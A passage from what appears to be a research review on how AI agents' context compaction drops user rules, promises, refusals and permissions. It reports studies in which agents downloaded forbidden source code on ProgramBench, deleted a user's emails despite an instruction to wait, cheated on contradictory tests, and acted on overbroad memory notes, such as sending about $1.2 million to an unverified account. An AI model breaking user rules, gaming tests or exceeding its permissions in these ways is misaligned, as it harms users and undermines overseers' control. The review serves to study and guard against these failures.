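| gpt-oss-120b (Anthropic) | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
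| gpt-oss-120b (Pi) | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Anthropic) | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (Pi) | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues' headline figure, an average retention of 17 per cent, is the plain mean of these 24 numbers, which vary widely. The first two methods write no summary. One keeps only the last five turns, so it was bound to lose a constraint from the first message, and the other, LLMLingua-2, deletes words that a small classifier rates as dispensable. The open-weight models that do write summaries average 9 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model tested, averages 50 per cent, on histories of 220,000 tokens.

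GPT-5.4-mini's results with Pi's prompt range from 98 per cent down to 6.7 per cent depending on the type of history, so the type of history can matter as much as the model. To reach 100,000 tokens, the researchers had to join an average of 128 separate WildChat conversations, compared with about seven Hermes Agent runs or one OpenResearcher run. They grouped conversations on similar topics, but WildChat is still best read as an extreme case, because few people hold a hundred conversations in one session and expect a rule from the first to apply in the last.

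On OpenResearcher, gpt-oss-120b retained only 8.4 per cent, even though it was summarizing trajectories it had generated itself. The other two open-weight models, given the same prompt, retained even less. A mismatch between agent and compactor therefore can't fully explain the losses. But the researchers inserted the constraint after the run was over, so the agent had never seen it or responded to it. We can learn little from this result about how a model summarizes instructions it has followed or broken.

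Retention reached about 90 per cent on Hermes Agent histories of 10,000 tokens but fell substantially as the histories grew. The summaries hardly grew. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens about a 10,000-token history and 631 about one ten times as long. At 100,000 tokens, the history was on average 182 times as long as its summary, so far more material had to fit into a similar few hundred words, with less room for each constraint. Compacting earlier might help, but it would also mean compacting more often.

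Summaries kept constraints more often when they appeared near the end of the history. With the same model, prompt and collection, retention was 36 per cent for constraints in the first user message, 57 per cent for the middle one and 80 per cent for the last. This is a problem for users, who tend to set their rules at the start. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between the constraint and the request for a summary, which comes right after the history. When they halved the history to 50,000 tokens, retention rose to 59, 70 and 81 per cent. The gain was largest where the distance had shrunk most, as their explanation predicts.

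On WildChat, retention rose quickly between one and ten repetitions of a constraint and levelled off at around 30 repetitions. Emphasis had a smaller effect. With Pi's prompt on Hermes Agent, retention rose from 24.4 per cent for the plainest wording to 38.3 per cent when the researchers called the constraint important. Preferences tended to survive best and process constraints worst. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in real coding sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work six times more often than specifications of what to build.

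All these constraints were synthetic, which may have made them easier to drop. When a constraint was inserted into a history, the agent's messages had been written without it. Such a history can open with a demand for bullet points and continue with hundreds of replies in paragraphs, so a compactor might reasonably treat the demand as outdated. Agents that are given a rule also sometimes repeat it as they work, and the inserted cases lack those reminders.

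Wang and colleagues addressed this with 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, the requests and bug reports the coding agents were responding to. The agents could see these constraints from the start. No compactor retained more than 28.6 per cent of them. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 per cent, because some agents had restated the constraint late in the run.

The effect on behaviour looks milder here. After compression with LLMLingua-2, which retained 0.8 per cent of the GitHub constraints, the model chose the compliant response in 80.2 per cent of cases. The other methods reached 82 to 86 per cent, and repeating the constraint after the summary gave 93 to 98 per cent. Many of these constraints probably ask for what a competent programmer would do anyway, or leave traces in the work. Losing an instruction to hold off on deleting emails is riskier, because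 carrying out the task without it means doing what the user had forbidden.

ConPACT also compacts each history only once. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested what happens when agents summarize summaries. In a chain of eight agents, each played one round of a small game with hidden rules and left a 300-character note for the next. For the two strongest models, letting each writer see the full record of earlier rounds recovered 70 and 82 per cent of the loss in the games where the loss was largest, so most of that loss came from relying on the previous note rather than from the length limit. With gpt-6.1-sol, 89 per cent of the facts stated correctly in one note were still correct in the next. An instruction that survived each compaction at that rate would have about an even chance of surviving six ($0.89^6 \approx 0.50$), though Liu's agents had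 to discover the rules for themselves, which is harder than copying a user's instruction.

### Keeping constraints outside the summary

As one remedy, Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's compaction prompt telling the model to preserve every constraint the user had set for the session. On WildChat, this raised retention of constraints from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

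Their second remedy, a constraint extractor, worked much better. After every user message, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) reads it, the agent's previous message and the list of constraints found so far. The model adds any new constraint to the list, with a short excerpt as evidence. The harness stores the list separately and attaches it to the summary at each compaction, so the compactor cannot drop anything from it.

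The list contained 90.3 per cent of the constraints on WildChat, 93.7 on Hermes Agent and 95.1 on OpenResearcher. Compliance rose by about 40 percentage points, to between 93.4 and 96.3 per cent. Processing was fast because the extractor skips the agent's messages and the tool outputs, which make up most of an agent's history. It took 0.03 seconds per history on OpenResearcher, where the user writes once, and at most 13 seconds on WildChat, where the user writes about 257 times.

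These results may overstate how well the extractor would work in practice. In the tests, the probe comes immediately after the list. After an agent has worked for another 80,000 tokens, the list is far back in its context, and the tests on full histories show that models often neglect distant constraints. The extractor was also weakest on action constraints, the type that would have protected Yue's emails, averaging 88.2 per cent. It only adds constraints to its list and removes duplicates, so a rule the user has withdrawn would stay there.

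The extractor might miss an instruction like Yue's. Its prompt limits it to recording instructions that would clearly still apply after the user had moved on to an unrelated question, and excludes those that belong to the current task. Yue's instruction to wait came in the same sentence as a request about one inbox. The inbox experiment did not include the extractor. Even when the user repeated the instruction directly, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

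### Instructions and promises

After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and said it had added a rule to MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction, requiring it to show her a plan and get her explicit approval before acting. "It won't happen again," it added. This assurance covers the same conduct as her original instruction, but the agent wrote it.

Software that protects user instructions can therefore miss a promise made by the agent. Pi's prompt specifies constraints "mentioned by user", and Wang and colleagues instruct their extractor not to take constraints from the agent's messages. A promise also tends to fall due later. The bookshop agent promised to list two wrong prices before it finished, so a failure to list them would not be visible until then.

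*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of promises. In its simulated workplace chat, a colleague asks the agent to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. A scripted reply in the agent's name promises to do it. Unrelated messages follow, and after 1 or 20 further steps the agent receives a notice that the condition holds.

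When nobody had cancelled the request and the agent had no policy on cancellations, the six models failed to keep the promise in 8 to 64 per cent of runs, with Llama-3.1-8B the highest and gpt-6.1-sol at 17 per cent. Some of these failures came from one type of task in which the request left out the text to be posted, so some models asked for it instead of acting. The longest conversations had 29 steps, and the study describes no compaction. The promise was still in the model's input when these failures occurred, so any failures caused by summaries would add to them.

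Wei and colleagues also let five of the models keep a ledger of promises, which the harness showed them after every message. With the ledger, four of the five almost stopped carrying out promises that the person concerned had cancelled. But without a rule on who may cancel, the models recorded a promise as cancelled in 42 to 85 per cent of the runs in which someone with no right to cancel it said it was cancelled. The researchers had entered the original promise in the ledger themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would have recorded its own promise unprompted.

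Other work on commitments addresses different questions. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether agents have the means to keep the promises they make to users, for example whether they can act after the conversation ends or remember anything in the next one. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, use "commitment" for anything in a conversation that later answers must respect. Their list of types includes goals, constraints, decisions and open questions, but no separate entry for the agent's promises.

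Nobody appears to have tested whether compaction summaries preserve an agent's own promises. ConPACT's method could test this with a small change. In half the cases, the user would tell the bookshop agent to list the two wrong prices before it finishes. In the other half, the agent would offer to do so in its own message, at the same point in the history and in nearly the same words. The same judge could look for the obligation in both sets of summaries, and any difference in retention would be due to who had stated it.

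## Rules against cheating in ProgramBench and user instructions in SWE-chat

Wang and colleagues assembled most of ConPACT's histories for the test and compacted each one once. Salle and colleagues let agents work for hours on long tasks and examined the summaries the agents wrote as they worked, sometimes more than 30 in a single run. They also examined summaries from real programming sessions, in which the instructions came from the users.

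### Three rules in the first message

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 tasks in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program. The agent gets the program's documentation and can run the finished program but not read its code. It must write source code that behaves the same way, and hidden tests compare the two programs. The originals are open source, so the easiest way to pass would be to download the code. The task prompt therefore includes three rules. The agent must not copy the original's source code or executable file into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation, which excludes a thin wrapper that calls the original program.

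Some models break these rules when they can. Yang and colleagues normally cut off the network, but in one experiment they gave four models internet access and still forbade cheating. By majority vote, nine judge models found cheating on 36 per cent of the tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 per cent for GPT-5 mini. In Salle and colleagues' runs, some agents downloaded the original source, so the internet ban depended at least partly on the agents obeying it.

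Salle and colleagues used two file managers, broot and nnn, as their main tasks, and added the programming language Lua when they analysed the summaries. They ran GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, with compaction thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have context windows of about a million tokens, so they compacted far earlier than usual. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely produced enough text to trigger compaction.

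All three rules appear only in the first user message, so they survive compaction only if the summary states them. The compaction prompt includes a request for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary explicitly stated each rule. One of the researchers also labelled 110 summaries without seeing the verdicts, and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the rule). In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge had counted a rule as present and the researcher had not, so the published figures probably understate how often the summaries omit the rules.

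### Loss over repeated compactions

On average, the first summary in a run lacked 0.92 of the three rules. The tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The models differed widely:

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Rules retained | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 9% | 99% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 41% | 90% | 25% |
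| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 83% | 43% | 0% |

These differences make the increase from 0.92 to 2.65 harder to interpret, because the models did not compact equally often. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 5 compactions per run across the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. Few Claude runs would have reached a tenth compaction, so the later averages come mostly from the two GPT models, which dropped more rules from the beginning. Part of the increase therefore reflects the change in which runs are included in the average. The rest is the compounding loss one would expect from summarizing summaries.

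GPT-5.3-Codex's very low retention may be related to the harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a source-code study of coding agents, reports that OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, puts the initial context back into the model's input when it compacts in the middle of a turn, which matches what the model saw in training. OpenAI's earlier documentation also described a form of compaction that kept every user message. A model trained under such conditions would have little need to repeat the user's rules in its summaries, but if it also left them out in OpenCode, they would be lost. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by having the same model write summaries in both harnesses and checking those summaries separately from the messages each harness restores.

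Some other harnesses would have kept the rules in context even if the summary omitted them. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents, Hermes keeps the first three messages intact and Mistral Vibe puts earlier user messages back after compaction. The OpenCode figures therefore measure how well models restate rules in their summaries, but not how often agents in general lose those rules from context.

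### Instructions in real coding sessions

The ProgramBench agents had no user to correct them. For sessions with a user, Salle and colleagues used the dataset from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents logged publicly. About 69 per cent of the data comes from Claude Code. These developers are early adopters, so their habits may not be typical.

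Salle and colleagues analyzed 44 sessions that included at least one compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 read each conversation up to the compaction and listed the explicit constraints that still applied, quoting the user's words for each. This produced 269 constraints. In a separate step, the model was given only the list and the next summary, and judged whether that summary would convey each constraint to an agent working from it.

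The summaries preserved 81 per cent of the constraints, but the losses varied by type. Feature requirements, which specify what to build, were the largest group, and the summaries dropped only 6.2 per cent of them. They dropped 35.9 per cent of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 36.8 per cent of scope exclusions, which limit what the agent may change. The bookshop owner's ban on changing prices would be a scope exclusion.

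The groups are small; for example, 14 of 39 process instructions were lost. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second, stricter judge, the overall loss was 24.5 per cent. Feature requirements were again lost least often, but the order of process instructions and scope exclusions was reversed. The difference between instructions about what to build and those about how to behave is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

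### Why 81 per cent here and 17 per cent in ConPACT

Both figures describe the share of user constraints that survive one compaction, but they come from very different tests.

| | ConPACT's main tests | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Compactor | Mostly small or open-weight models, and two methods that write no summary | Claude Code |
| Source of constraints | Researchers inserted them into finished histories | Developers stated them during their work |
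| Position | First user message, at least 100,000 tokens back | Anywhere before the compaction |
| Kinds of constraint | Rules on how to do the task | Rules on how to do the task, and requirements for the product |
| Standard for retention | The summary states the constraint | The summary states or clearly implies it |
| Average retention | 17% | 81% |

The choice of model probably accounts for much of the gap. On ProgramBench, with the same rules and compaction prompt, retention ranged from 9 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex to 83 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. ConPACT did not test any model in Claude Opus 4.6's class, and its average also includes two methods that preserved almost nothing.

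Feature requirements explain less of the gap in retention between SWE-chat and ConPACT. They make up 36 per cent of the SWE-chat constraints, while ConPACT excludes them because it defines a side constraint as separate from the task's goal. Without them, retention in SWE-chat falls only from 81 to 74 per cent. Retention of process instructions and scope exclusions is about 64 per cent, still far above ConPACT's average.

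The way developers give instructions also favours retention in SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back against its output on about half of their prompts. A correction often repeats an instruction or brings it closer to the end of the history, and both improved retention in ConPACT. Natural wording alone does not seem to be enough, since Wang and colleagues also found low retention for constraints from GitHub issues. But those constraints appeared in a single opening message, and the compactors were again small or open-weight models.

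The SWE-chat figure may also be somewhat too high, for two reasons. The judge accepted constraints that the summary only implied, and a description of a finished feature can easily imply the requirement behind it. Claude Sonnet 5 also compiled the list of constraints under instructions to favour precision over quantity, so it may have missed passing remarks. A compactor might miss the same remarks, and those losses would not be counted.

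Claude Code's compaction prompt could also matter. The blog post *Claude Code's Compaction Engine* (barazany.dev) reports that the prompt specifies nine sections, including one for all user messages. This is weak evidence because the post relies on Claude's analysis of the source code, but such a section would favour user instructions more than ConPACT's short default prompt does. Developers may also keep their most important standing rules in the project's main instruction file, which Claude Code restores from disk, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The SWE-chat analysis counted only instructions given in conversation.

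Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Running ConPACT's histories through Claude Code's models and prompt would separate the effect of the compactor from the effect of the constraints.

### Enough to continue, but not to continue correctly

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the rules only to continue correctly. For example, an agent rebuilding nnn has to know which program it is building, which files it has written and which tests still fail, but it can keep writing code without knowing that it is forbidden to use the internet.

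This fits the SWE-chat results, in which summaries kept product requirements but often dropped instructions about conduct. Repetition would also produce this pattern. An agent building a feature mentions it in plans, file names and test results, so the requirement appears many times in the text being compacted. An instruction not to touch a folder may appear only once, since an agent that obeys it has no reason to mention it again. Comparing feature requirements and scope exclusions that appear equally often in the trajectory would help distinguish the two explanations. Neither explains the difference between models, since Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of the rules with the same prompt and tasks.

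Task scores barely reveal the loss, whatever its cause. Raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens cut GPT-5.4's average number of compactions from 15 to 2, but its scores hardly changed, and neither did Claude Opus 4.6's. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed and the agent's work stays in files on disk that it can reread. The rules against cheating are not in those files, and ordinary scoring does not test whether the agent follows them.

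GPT-5.3-Codex was the exception, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its ProgramBench scores were roughly the same across thresholds, even though its summaries there left out almost every rule.

Changing the compaction method did not raise scores either. In one variant, the harness saved the complete history to a file and the summary included the file's location. The agent could then recover everything, but neither of the larger-context models did noticeably better on PaperBench, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

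Of the three models, only GPT-5.4 did worse on PaperBench when the harness cleared older reasoning before the summary. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4 lost 16 points and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed close to its baseline, possibly because it and Haiku come from the same developer.

No change of compaction method significantly changed ProgramBench scores, so a developer who chose a compactor by its score could not tell from it that the compactor was losing the rules. Salle and colleagues break down the loss of rules by model and by position in the run, but not by compaction method, so it is unclear whether a smaller summarizer also drops more of them.

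Anthropic's documentation advises developers to write their own compaction prompt if the default loses information needed in later turns. This advice has limits, because the ProgramBench prompt already mentioned constraints and GPT-5.3-Codex still left out all three rules in 80 per cent of its summaries.

### Does losing a rule lead to cheating?

Salle and colleagues state in their main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules cannot explain why an agent started to cheat. They also raise the possibility that cheating leads to the loss of rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule when it writes its summary may have little reason to restate that rule.

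The timing data in the appendix support this account for only one of the three models. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the runs with cheating and quoted the evidence, such as a command that downloaded broot's source code from GitHub. The researchers located those quotations in the logs to find the first violation in each run, then checked whether the latest summary still contained the rule the agent had broken.

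| Model | Runs with cheating | Began after a summary without the rule | Began after a summary with the rule | Began before any compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

Each model's total includes one run without a verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 usually cheated within about the first 30 of roughly 1,400 steps, when all the rules were still in its context. The two GPT models usually cheated after a compaction. In 15 of the 18 later cases with a verdict, the latest summary lacked the relevant rule.

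Fifteen of the 18 violations followed a summary that lacked the rule, but this is weak evidence that the omissions caused them, because summaries usually lacked the rules anyway. Salle and colleagues also examined 60 runs in which the agent had broken no rule before its first compaction. In those runs, any given rule was missing from the summary 79 per cent of the time. If missing rules had no effect on behaviour, about 14 of the 18 violations would still have followed a summary without the rule.

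A fairer comparison is between how often agents broke a rule after summaries that omitted it and after summaries that kept it. The 60 runs contain 1,660 compactions, and with three rules each that makes 4,980 cases. Before the next compaction, agents broke the rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary omitted it (0.6 per cent) and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary kept it (0.3 per cent). All 26 violations were of the internet ban, and the rates for that rule alone are 1.8 and 0.9 per cent.

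Agents broke rules about twice as often when the summary left them out, but there are too few cases to rely on this difference. Even if the summaries had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in three (p = 0.33). The test also treats the cases as independent, although many come from the same run. It also pools the models, so if the model that drops the most rules also downloads the most code for unrelated reasons, the same ratio would appear without either causing the other.

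The SWE-chat sessions show a difference in the same direction, but it is just as inconclusive. Agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19 per cent). Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. The gap was widest for process instructions, where agents violated 4 of 7 dropped ones and 3 of 19 preserved ones, but they violated none of the 6 dropped scope exclusions that became relevant.

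The length of a run could produce such a link on its own. *Governance Decay* (2026), a study of safety rules lost in compaction, cites work by Gamage in which models obeyed prohibitions less as a conversation grew. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over a long context rather than to deletion of the rule. Longer runs also contain more compactions and offer more opportunities to cheat. In another analysis, Salle and colleagues set the score of every run with a violation to zero. Ordinary scores stayed flat with more compactions, while the adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. They note that run length could explain the fall, and each group contained at most three violations per model.

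The reverse explanation, that cheating causes the summaries to lose the rules, can't be the main one either. In the 60 runs without early cheating, the summaries still dropped most of the rules. Claude Opus 4.6, whose violations mostly came before any compaction, also kept the rules best. Cheating could still have a smaller effect, which one could look for by comparing Claude Opus 4.6's first summaries in runs with and without early cheating.

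### Experiments that could separate cause and effect

To test whether a missing rule leads to cheating, researchers could stop a run at a compaction before any violation, write two summaries that differ only in whether they state the internet ban, and continue the run many times from each. More cheating in the runs without the ban would show that omitting it matters. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in their inbox experiment when they repeated the user's instruction after compaction.

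If the true rates on ProgramBench were 1.8 and 0.9 per cent, the same test would need about 2,500 independent continuations of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A task that tempts agents more strongly would need far fewer. Violations are also hard to detect. In Yang and colleagues' test with internet access, the nine judges disagreed on 40 to 57 per cent of the tasks for the three models that cheated most.

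Testing the reverse direction requires changing the history while keeping the compactor the same. The researchers would take a trajectory in which the agent downloaded the original source and make a copy in which a permitted step replaces the download. They would compact both versions many times and count how often the summaries restate the ban. If summaries of the version with the download omitted the ban more often, cheating would be contributing to the loss.

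Even that result wouldn't show why a compactor omits the ban. It might do so because the ban reflects badly on the agent, or because the successful download makes the ban seem to no longer apply. It would help to check whether the same summaries mention the download. The existing figures don't include this information, because Salle and colleagues told their judge to look only for the rules and ignore any violations that a summary described.

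## Refusals and permissions in an agent's own memory

A summary can keep a user's rule but lose the agent's refusal under that rule, or the reverse. The SWE-chat and ProgramBench figures cover only rules. A refusal is harder to preserve, because a record that the agent refused is not enough for it to decide what to do the next time someone asks.

### What the record of a refusal has to contain

Suppose the bookshop owner has told her agent that customer data may leave the shop only with her approval. A freelance designer preparing the newsletter, who can also write to the agent, asks it to email her the customer file. The agent declines because the owner hasn't approved this, and goes back to moving stock records. To act correctly later, it needs a record with five elements.

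| Element | In this case | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What someone asked for | Email the customer file to the designer | The agent doesn't recognize the request when it comes up again |
| Who asked | The designer | The agent may take the request for the owner's, and so for approval |
| The outcome | The agent declined | The request looks unanswered |
| The ground | The owner had not approved | The agent doesn't know what would change the answer |
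| Whether the ground still applies | No approval at the time of the summary | The agent assumes that approval has come, or keeps refusing after it has |

The reason for a refusal matters because it determines what would lift the refusal. The owner's approval would be enough for the agent to grant the designer's request. If the agent had declined because its email tool was broken, the tool would need to be repaired, and approval would make no difference. The agent's earlier refusal to copy card numbers might stand whatever the owner says.

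A compactor can record only whether the reason for a refusal applied when it wrote the summary, so the agent has to check again before it relies on the record. Stored permissions have a similar problem. Software that saves a user's consent keeps only part of what justified it, so the saved permission can match a later action whose circumstances are different. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) similarly recommends saving the circumstances with the consent and asking the user again if there has been a relevant change.

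### From "declined" to "next step"

An agent can mishandle the designer's request after two compactions even if neither summary contains an invented fact. In the trajectory, the agent declined to send the file without approval. The first summary shortens this to "file not yet sent", which would also be true if the agent had simply not got round to sending it.

At the next compaction, the compactor sees only the shortened phrase. Anthropic's default prompt includes an instruction to list next steps, and the compactor takes the unsent file for one. It writes "next step: send the file", and the agent sends it. If the summary still contains the owner's rule, the agent might notice the conflict, but it might also assume that someone has already given approval. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent can't tell after compaction which entries the compactor merely inferred.

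Summaries written with the prompts of real products differ in much the same way. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) used banking tasks in which a permission system outside the agent had blocked a transfer the user never requested. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, wrote the summaries. It recorded the transfer as blocked when given the prompt from Google's Gemini CLI, but as pending work when given the prompt from OpenHands, an open-source agent. The permission system then derived new permissions from the summary. Among summaries that had kept the account number, these permissions included the account in 3 of 20 cases with Gemini CLI's prompt and 9 of 11 with OpenHands'.

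Recording a refusal without the reason did not reliably keep the account out of the new permissions. Among summaries that used words such as "declined", "refused" or "blocked" for the account, the new permissions still named it in 58 of 137 cases. They named it in none of the 65 cases where the summary also gave a warning, such as that the account was suspicious or did not come from the user, but those summaries may have differed in other ways too. When Fei and colleagues added one warning sentence to 150 summaries and changed nothing else, the number of permissions naming the account fell from 92 to 58. Giving the reason therefore helps, but less than the first comparison suggests.

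In these tests, the refusals came from the permission system. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether an assistant's own refusal survives compaction or the resumption of a saved session. ConPACT's results can't show this, because Wang and colleagues told their judge to look only for the user's instruction and to ignore whether the assistant had followed or acknowledged it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that models refused less readily when they received the context only in a compressed internal form. That finding is about new refusals rather than the memory of old ones, and the compressed form was not a written summary.

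A direct test would not be hard to build. An agent would decline a request because it lacked approval, the harness would compact the history, and a judge would check the summary for the five elements. The agent would then receive the same request again, with the owner's approval in only half the runs. Researchers could count how often the agent complied when it shouldn't and how often it refused when it no longer had reason to.

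### Log entries that became permissions

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how a model treats the record of an agent's refusals. In its benchmark, EAL-BENCH, a writer model reads an organization's history and keeps a memory of who may do what. An executor model receives a request and that memory, but not the history, and decides whether to carry out the request. A program computes a hidden ledger from the valid approvals alone, and this ledger determines whether the action is authorized. Requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, which makes one request authorized and the other unauthorized. The researchers tested seven writers and two executors on invented cases from purchasing, cybersecurity and share trading.

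In one purchasing case, where nobody is trying to deceive the agent, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to 6,000 dollars, and later narrows the permission to lunches. A purchasing system with no authority to grant permissions then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copies this category into the permission, and the executor places a 6,000-dollar order for refreshments.

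The writers made far more errors when they worked as a compactor does, from the previous memory and the newest part of the history, than when they read the whole history at once. With permissions stored as structured records, the executors carried out 27.7 per cent of unauthorized requests after step-by-step updates and 0.8 per cent after a full reading. With free text, the rates were 14.9 and 1.3 per cent. To check that the memory was at fault, Cerruti and colleagues repeated 390 trials in which it contained a false permission. The executors acted on the false permission in 386 of these trials, but in only one after the researchers corrected the memory.

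To see what happens when the agent's own decisions enter its memory, the researchers added a log line after each request stating the executor's decision. The writer used that line to update the memory before the next request. The control condition started from the same memory and had the same number of updates, but the writer made them from notices with no content. Both conditions went through the requests three times.

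The writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. In one purchasing run, the executor escalated an unauthorized $5,700 order for coffee service, passing the decision to someone else. The log recorded the escalation and the order details. From that line alone, the writer, GLM 5.2, created an active permission for that exact buyer, vendor, category and amount. A single update turned an action the agent had held back from into one its memory listed as permitted, whereas the designer's file took two summaries to go from "declined" to "next step".

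Three models judged where the errors came from. Of the 280 failures that entered through the agent's log lines, they attributed 271 to the writer mistaking an escalation, a refusal or an order for approval. The judges used one label for all three, so the number that began as refusals is unknown. An order the agent placed is at least weak evidence that someone allowed it, whereas an escalation is evidence that nobody had.

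The new permissions changed behaviour less than one would expect from their number. After three rounds, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.7 percentage points higher than in the control (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 4.6). The share of legitimate requests that executors carried out was 14.3 points lower (10.8 to 17.8).

| Domain | Unauthorized requests carried out: own log | Control | Legitimate requests carried out: own log | Control |
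|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 28.8% | 21.2% | 63.5% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 7.9% | 7.7% | 62.9% | 87.7% |
| Trading | 42.9% | 42.6% | 96.4% | 97.3% |

Nearly all of the increase in unauthorized actions came from purchasing, and most of the lost legitimate work came from cybersecurity. The overall increase may have been small partly because the 171 records were spread over 504 runs with several requests each, so most requests had no matching invented permission.

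The test software generated the log lines, each a short statement of a decision. A compaction summary mixes such decisions with everything else the agent did, which could make a misreading more or less likely. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often misreadings occur in compaction, but it shows that some writers misread a refusal or escalation even when the text they are given states it.

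### How a permission grows

When an agent refuses because it lacks approval, the refusal also depends on what it remembers about other approvals. If the bookshop owner once said that the agent needn't ask before deleting a scratch file, and its notes record this as "doesn't want to be asked for confirmation", the agent no longer seems to have a reason to withhold the customer file. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless permissions come to cover other actions in this way.

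The experiment began with 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user objected with one of six phrases like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and used its memory tool to write a note for future sessions. Pairing each chore with each phrase gave 120 combinations per model.

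The researchers then gave each agent a serious task in a new session, using 200 simulated scenarios, half from everyday life and half from coding. In each scenario, a user made a request, and the details revealed a reason to check with the user before acting. The system prompt told the agent to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. A model judge rated the stakes out of 10, with a median of 2 for the earlier chores and 9 for the serious tasks. Each agent had either no memory of the earlier chore, the raw transcript of it, or its own note about it.

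The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted without asking, averaged over the everyday and coding scenarios.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

In one case, a user told Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results and said, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, a payment configuration would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent questioned the account in all ten runs without memory, but applied the configuration in all ten runs with the note.

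Newer models did better on these tasks, and Fable 5 was nearly unaffected, but newer models don't do better with every kind of memory. In another experiment, agents wrote notes while repairing outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do. The agents then received problems whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by only 4 points and Fable 5's by about 1.

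### Why narrow notes did not help much

Liang and colleagues had a model rate the breadth of permission in notes about confirmation, on a scale from 0 (permission for one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission that includes irreversible actions). The model rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by two levels on average. Narrower notes led to unsafe actions only slightly less often, in 79 per cent of runs for notes at level 2 or below, compared with 86 per cent for notes at level 4.

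Narrow wording offered little protection because an agent can broaden a permission when it reads a note as well as when it writes one. The raw transcripts contained the user's exact words and the trivial chore they referred to, but still raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from under 1 per cent to 33 per cent because the agent drew the general rule itself when reading them. The researchers call this read-time overgeneralization and acknowledge that their experiments don't explain why it happens.

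The way the software presented the memory may have contributed. It placed the memory before the task, under a heading stating that the memory loads at the start of every session, and a model could reasonably infer from this that the contents apply to the current task. A note on a narrow subject, such as "delete scratch files without asking", can also read as a lasting rule.

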